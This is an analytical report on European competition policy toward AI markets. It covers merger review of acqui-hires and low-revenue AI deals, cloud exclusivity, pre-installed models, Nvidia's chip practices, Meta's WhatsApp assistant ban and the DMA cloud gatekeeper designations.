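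Germany came closer to a review than the seven member states had. Its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can examine a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in the country. In November 2024 the authority announced in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, together with the agreements on finance and technology, amounted to a takeover of Inflection. The deal met the value threshold, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users to meet the operations test, so the authority closed the case.

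Andreas Mundt, president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office, has since proposed lowering the price threshold to €300 million and taking account of a company's potential or future business in Germany, according to the law firm Noerr. The lower threshold would not affect a case like Inflection, where the price was already above €400 million. Counting future business might, but companies would find the outcome of that test harder to predict than one based on existing users.

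### Review under Article 102 and national call-in powers

An authority may still be able to act when a deal meets no merger threshold. In the Towercast judgment of March 2023, which concerned French television transmission, the Court of Justice allowed national authorities and courts to examine a dominant firm's acquisition under Article 102 after the deal had closed. The authority must prove that the buyer was already dominant and that the purchase substantially impeded competition. Proof that the purchase made the buyer somewhat stronger is not enough.

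Towercast would be of limited use against a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection. An authority would first have to show that Microsoft dominated a market such as consumer chatbots. By then, the engineers might have spent years working on Microsoft's products, and the old company would be hard to rebuild. Vestager preferred review before completion, which she considered quicker, more effective and more certain for companies.

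She put more hope in national call-in powers, which let an authority review deals below its ordinary thresholds. An authority that can review a deal under its own law can arguably also refer it to Brussels without breaching the Illumina/Grail judgment. The Dutch authority asked for such a power when it withdrew its referral request over Inflection.

Boyce (2026) reports in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* that by June 2026 nine EU countries had call-in powers and another twelve were due to get them. Geoffrey Gray of the Irish competition authority called the powers "pro-business" because Ireland and others had raised their ordinary thresholds at the same time. Ireland's new thresholds, due on 1 July, would remove about half of its roughly 100 yearly merger cases. Apart from Italy, nearly every country with the power had used it only once. That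 counts against the fear of constant intervention, but it also means companies have few past cases from which to predict the next one.

### Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai

On 31 October 2024, less than two months after the Illumina/Grail judgment, the Commission agreed to review Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides computing work among AI chips. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, so the purchase did not meet the EU thresholds or those of any member state. Italy's competition authority had used its power to call in the deal and asked the Commission to take it. The Commission cleared the purchase in December.

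Nvidia already had its approval, but on 10 January 2025 it asked the EU's General Court to annul the referral. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025) summarises its two arguments. First, Nvidia contends that the Commission repeated the error of the Illumina/Grail case by accepting the referral of a deal below every threshold. In its view, Italy's power is loosely defined, discretionary and available only after the event, so referrals based on it breach legal certainty, proportionality and equal treatment. Second, it argues that Italy made its request too late.

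Whether the main argument succeeds depends on how broadly one reads the earlier judgment. The seven countries in the Inflection case had no power to review it, whereas Italy had such a power under its own law. On a narrow reading, that difference makes the referral lawful. But if the judgment protects companies' ability to know in advance where they must file, a call-in can create much the same uncertainty as the policy the court struck down. At the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before national courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). The question suggests that they wondered whether part of the complaint belonged in the Italian courts, but it does not show how they will rule.

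The court has scheduled its judgment for 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, countries would keep their national call-in powers but could no longer use them to refer a case to the Commission. Several authorities might then review the same deal at different times, which Gray called a "huge headache". Companies could also be worse off, since a referral replaces the separate reviews of the countries that join it with a single one.

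### Hugging Face and the next deals

Nvidia faces a much larger test in Europe after agreeing in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models and data. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported a price of $12.93 billion and that the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) predicted significant concern from EU regulators.

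Nvidia is buying all of Hugging Face, so the deal clearly gives it control. EU jurisdiction is less certain. Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million worldwide, too little for the main EU turnover test. It could meet the alternative test only if most of its sales were in the EU and spread across at least three member states.

Germany's price threshold is another possible basis for review. At almost $13 billion, the deal is far above €400 million, so the threshold would apply if Hugging Face has substantial operations in Germany. Hugging Face has a better chance of meeting that condition than Pi had, because developers around the world use its site. If it does, Germany could review the purchase itself or ask the Commission to take it. Such a referral would be less vulnerable to Nvidia's arguments in the Run:ai case than one based on a call-in, because the threshold is fixed in advance.

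The US Justice Department is already asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would let the company control a key distribution point for AI and use it against competitors, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open.

The department was reportedly also examining Nvidia's $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq, and whether Nvidia had structured it to avoid merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives but did not buy the company. Under the Commission's reasoning on Inflection, the outcome in Europe would depend on whether Nvidia had taken everything it needed to replace Groq in the market, and on what business Groq still had. If Nvidia hired only the top executives, it did less than Microsoft did with Inflection.

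EU legislators have not changed the turnover thresholds since the Illumina/Grail judgment. The review of the merger guidelines in Ribera's portfolio cannot give the Commission power over more deals, because guidelines explain how it judges the effects of deals it can already review. For now, Europe's ability to review the purchase of an AI company with low sales depends largely on national law and on whether a country that has the power decides to use it.

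## Whether exclusive deals, pre-installed models and scarce chips shut out rivals

Outside merger control, whether an arrangement shuts out rivals depends largely on what they can obtain elsewhere. In 2024 Vestager's officials looked into this for three arrangements: the clauses that made Microsoft the only cloud provider for OpenAI, Google's deal to put an AI model on Samsung phones, and the way Nvidia sells its chips.

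### Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI made Microsoft's Azure its exclusive cloud provider. Such a clause can hurt other cloud companies because they lose a customer that buys enormous amounts of computing, and they cannot offer OpenAI's models to their own business customers. A bank that wanted those models from its cloud provider had to use Azure, and might then move other work there too. Kowalski and colleagues listed the obstacles that make it hard to leave again: free credits, discounts for committing to a level of spending, software licensing terms, and systems that do not work well together.

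Rival developers can also suffer. If a cloud company reserves scarce chips for its partner, everyone else waits longer or pays more.

The size of the harm depends on how much of the market the exclusivity clause covers. Suppose AI developers buy €100 billion of cloud computing a year. If the exclusive customer accounts for €5 billion of that, other cloud providers can still compete for €95 billion. If it accounts for €50 billion, the remaining business may be too small for them to build data centres on the scale that keeps costs down.

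An investor may have ordinary reasons for wanting exclusivity. If a cloud company builds a supercomputer for one developer, the developer might train its model there and then move it to a cheaper host. Exclusivity protects the investment, and part of the money comes back as cloud revenue. An exclusivity clause alone is therefore poor evidence of a plan to exclude rivals.

In June 2024, Vestager made a follow-up request about how "certain exclusivity clauses" affected competitors, according to the speech in IEU Monitoring. Stolton (2024) reported in *The EU plans to grill Microsoft rivals about the $13 billion* that officials would question Microsoft's rivals. Such questions can lead to a formal investigation and eventually to a fine of up to 10% of a company's revenue. Microsoft said it was ready to answer any further questions.

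Microsoft's best defence was that its largest cloud rivals also had strong models to sell. Google developed its own, and Amazon had a partnership with Anthropic. An exclusive deal does less damage when the other big clouds have comparable models. This defence is weaker for smaller cloud companies, which had no leading developer's models to offer.

Microsoft and OpenAI have since ended most of the exclusivity themselves. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy it elsewhere if Microsoft declined. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right as well, and OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Other businesses could still build OpenAI's models into their software only through Azure. A revised agreement in April 2026 allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any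 cloud.

This sequence supports those who wanted to wait, since the companies agreed to end a restriction that had worried the authorities. But the first big change took five and a half years, and the CMA was still investigating the partnership when it came, so scrutiny may have helped. A $250 billion purchase commitment can also have some of the same effect as an exclusive clause, because a customer that has promised so much to one supplier has less to spend with others.

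### Gemini Nano on Samsung phones

Gemini Nano is Google's small model for phones. When Samsung launched its Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024, it agreed to use Google's AI both on the device and through Google's cloud. Vestager's officials sent requests for information to find out how pre-installing Gemini Nano affected other developers.

Defaults matter because most people keep what comes with their phone. A user who dislikes a chatbot can easily download another, but a model built into the phone is harder to replace because it takes up storage and memory and the phone's own features depend on it. App developers also have a reason to use the built-in model, since otherwise every user would have to download a second one. Kowalski and colleagues described a concern that such agreements might make it harder for other models to get onto phones, or for users to reach them.

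The closest precedent is the Google Android case. In July 2018 the Commission, with Vestager in charge of competition, fined Google €4.34 billion. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store, which they could hardly do without, had to install Google's search app and its Chrome browser. Google also stopped them from selling devices that ran unapproved versions of Android. In September 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision and reduced the fine slightly. However, it rejected the finding that Google had broken the law by paying manufacturers to install its search service exclusively. The judges thought the Commission had not properly shown that those payments could shut out an equally efficient competitor.

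The terms of the Samsung deal are therefore decisive. If Google required Gemini Nano as a condition of access to the app store, the case would closely resemble the old one. If Samsung chose the model because it was good or because Google paid for its placement, officials would have to prove the effect on competitors in detail. Samsung is a large company with its own AI research and is well able to bargain. Kowalski and colleagues acknowledged that a model on the device also has advantages for users, including speed and privacy.

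DG Competition was still examining the Samsung agreement in September 2024. In January 2026 the Commission addressed a related problem by opening proceedings under the DMA to specify how Google must give other companies' AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. These proceedings do not require proof that any particular contract excluded a rival, but they concern access to the operating system and do not determine whether the Samsung agreement was lawful.

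### Nvidia and the shortage of chips

On a visit to Singapore in July 2024, Vestager warned of a "huge bottleneck" in the supply of Nvidia's AI chips. Her officials had put questions to the company, but she called this "really preliminary" and said it did not yet amount to regulatory action. In *There's a 'huge bottleneck' in Nvidia AI chips*, Heijmans and Stolton (2024) gave estimates of above 80% for Nvidia's market share at the time. Vestager said a company in that position may not do everything a small one can. She also thought secondary markets in AI chips might encourage innovation and fair competition.

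For a newcomer, cost was as serious an obstacle as the wait for chips, which had been nearly a year at the end of 2023. A single H100 could cost $30,000 to $40,000, so 10,000 of them could cost $300 million to $400 million, excluding the building, electricity and networking equipment.

The shortage eased quickly, which is a reason not to treat it as permanent. One press report cited by Kowalski and colleagues put the wait for Nvidia's chips at eight to twelve weeks by April 2024. Customers continued to queue for them even though, according to another report, a competing chip from the American company AMD was priced at $10,000 to $15,000, so 10,000 would have cost $100 million to $150 million.

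Software is part of the reason, because developers have written much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and adapting it to other chips takes time and skilled engineers. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), an article for the American think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, lists lock-in to closed software among the regulators' main worries.

High prices and long queues do not by themselves break competition law. The questions became more specific later in 2024, when the Commission sent questionnaires to Nvidia's competitors and customers, according to Silicon UK's *EU Probes Nvidia AI Chip Business Practices*, citing Reuters. Officials asked whether Nvidia's contracts required customers to buy its networking equipment along with its chips, and whether the two were technically tied.

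Nvidia and other companies sell the networking equipment that lets thousands of chips work as one computer. A customer desperate for chips might accept Nvidia's equipment even if a competitor's were cheaper or better, particularly if refusing meant getting the chips later. The competitor would then lose the sale because it had no chips to offer. Nvidia could achieve much the same without any contract by designing its chips to work properly only with its own equipment.

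Nvidia replied that it competes on merit and supports customer choice and open industry standards. It can reasonably argue that chips and networks perform better when one company designs them together. That justifies selling a combined system to customers who want one, but not refusing to sell the chips separately.

The Commission has brought several cases against chipmakers before. The European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a note to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, recalled three of them:

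- The Commission decided in 2009 that Intel had abused its dominance through rebates to computer makers that bought nearly all their processors from it, and through payments to delay or limit products containing a competitor's. In 2022 the General Court annulled the finding on rebates and the whole fine. The Commission imposed a new one in 2023, for the payments alone.
- In 2019 it found that Qualcomm had sold phone chips below cost to two important customers in order to eliminate a smaller competitor, Icera. The General Court confirmed the decision in September 2024.
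- In October 2019 it ordered Broadcom to suspend exclusivity terms in agreements with six equipment makers while it investigated. A year later Broadcom promised, among other things, to stop using discounts and other advantages to win more than half of a manufacturer's worldwide orders.

A case against Nvidia could follow any of these patterns. The Intel case shows how long a fine can take and how much detail the courts demand. The Broadcom case took about a year from the provisional order to binding promises. A similar promise from Nvidia would resolve most of the concern about networking equipment.

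The authorities have moved slowly on Nvidia. In September 2023, French officials raided a graphics card company widely understood to be Nvidia. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the Commission was holding off on a formal investigation because of the French one. At the end of 2025, the European Union still spoke only of "preliminary investigations" into the markets for cloud computing and AI chips, though it thought the chip shortage had made dominant firms' products almost indispensable.

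The Commission decided two merger reviews in Nvidia's favour. In December 2019 it unconditionally cleared Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, after examining whether Nvidia could use its strength in data-centre chips to shut out rival networking suppliers. In its 2024 review of the Run:ai purchase, it asked whether Nvidia might make its chips incompatible with rival software, or Run:ai's software incompatible with rival chips. It concluded that Nvidia had neither the ability nor the incentive, because many of the relevant tools were open source or widely used. The Run:ai finding covers only software. The Mellanox review did consider networking equipment, but it was a forecast made before the generative AI boom and does not cover how Nvidia has sold its chips since.

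The largest AI developers have found suppliers besides Nvidia. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's own AI chips, and OpenAI agreed to buy very large numbers of AMD chips. These deals weaken the claim that every AI developer needs Nvidia. The alternatives are less useful to a start-up, which cannot place an order big enough to justify rewriting its software and would have to rent Google's chips from a company that also competes with it.

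### The order to keep WhatsApp open

Vestager's successor, Teresa Ribera, acted first on distribution. Ribera (2026) recalled in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that, until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside Meta's WhatsApp. Meta had changed its terms in October 2025 to exclude general-purpose assistants other than its own Meta AI.

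The Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 and set out its preliminary objections in February. Meta then offered to let competitors back in for a fee, which can exclude them as effectively as a ban if it is too high. Ribera rejected the offer because the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", as Newsday (2026) reported.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta's conduct "at first sight infringes EU competition rules" and threatened serious and irreparable harm. EUbusiness reported that Meta had five working days to restore the terms in force before 15 October 2025 and must keep them until the final decision. Meta said it would appeal.

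This was an interim measure, like the order the Commission had given Broadcom. *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the Commission can impose such a measure before finishing its investigation if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of lasting damage. On the apparent infringement, the Commission concluded that Meta appeared to have dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

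The order came less than eight months after Meta changed its terms. That is fast compared with the Intel case, and it fits Vestager's argument that an authority should act before a market tips. But if the Commission eventually clears Meta, the company will have had to serve its competitors free of charge needlessly. There is also a serious argument that the assistants did not need WhatsApp, since anyone can reach ChatGPT through its app or website. That argument is more convincing for ChatGPT, which people already look for by name, than for Luzia or Poke.

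### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers

On 18 November 2025 the Commission began to investigate whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure should count as gatekeepers under the DMA, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). Neither meets the act's numerical thresholds, but the Commission can still designate a service if other evidence shows that it is an important gateway with an entrenched position. The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) described this route as unusual.

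In June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft should be designated as gatekeepers for their cloud services, the two largest in the EU. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cited their investments, their large customer bases and the cost of switching away from them. The Commission also found that their AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that both companies appeared to keep a large share of the extra demand AI created. This is close to the harm that Vestager's officials had asked about in connection with OpenAI, although the Commission can designate a gatekeeper without proving that any one contract caused that harm.

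Microsoft objected that the Commission was ignoring "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini", according to Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units*. Microsoft had made a similar point about Google in 2024. The objection is partly fair, because rules that bind only two of the three largest cloud providers could help the third. But Google's cloud is smaller in Europe, and the Commission can still investigate it later.

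The Commission's final decision on designating AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the DMA is late. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, cited a Bloomberg report that a draft existed and that designation would come that month. In early December, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who still expected designation, but the Commission had not confirmed it by 6 December, according to Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*.

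Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply if the Commission designated their cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. It is uncertain how much would change for AI developers, and the Commission is still investigating whether the act's obligations suit cloud services. Whatever it decides, from 12 January 2027 another EU law, the Data Act, will remove one obstacle to switching by banning cloud companies from charging customers to move their data and services elsewhere.

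### What the new developers can tell us

Several new rivals have appeared, though one might expect few if large firms were shutting them out. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download, and it came close to the best American models of the time. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, also built models that competed with those of OpenAI and Google.

These cases are strong evidence that a few companies had not already closed the market for foundation models. DeepSeek reported training the model on which R1 is built with about 2,000 Nvidia chips, a fifth of the number in the calculation above. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but it suggests that a skilled team could do more with scarce hardware than many people had assumed.

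The two newcomers' success is much weaker evidence about the markets on either side. Both trained on Nvidia's chips, so they added to Nvidia's sales and did not weaken its position. xAI was able to install about 100,000 of the chips in 2024 because its founder could raise billions of dollars. A university spin-off with a good idea and €20 million could not buy nearly that many. Counting successful entrants also leaves out companies that gave up or never started.

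AI companies that have already entered the market can also be shut out if they depend on another company to reach customers. Luzia and Poke had built assistants and found users on WhatsApp before Meta changed its terms and closed it to them.

Concern about this has spread beyond the officials who signed the 2024 joint statement. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, who led the US Justice Department's antitrust division after Kanter, worries about a dominant cloud provider favouring its own AI products through price, bundling or better access to computing. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey argue that market power in AI does "double harm" because it lowers the wages of the workers AI displaces and raises the price of AI.

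The terms developers get for computing would be a better test of exclusion than the number of developers. If an independent developer pays about the same as a cloud company's partner and waits about as long, the partnerships probably exclude few rivals. If it pays far more or waits far longer, a market full of start-ups may still depend on the goodwill of a few suppliers. Those figures are in confidential contracts, which the Commission has the power to demand.
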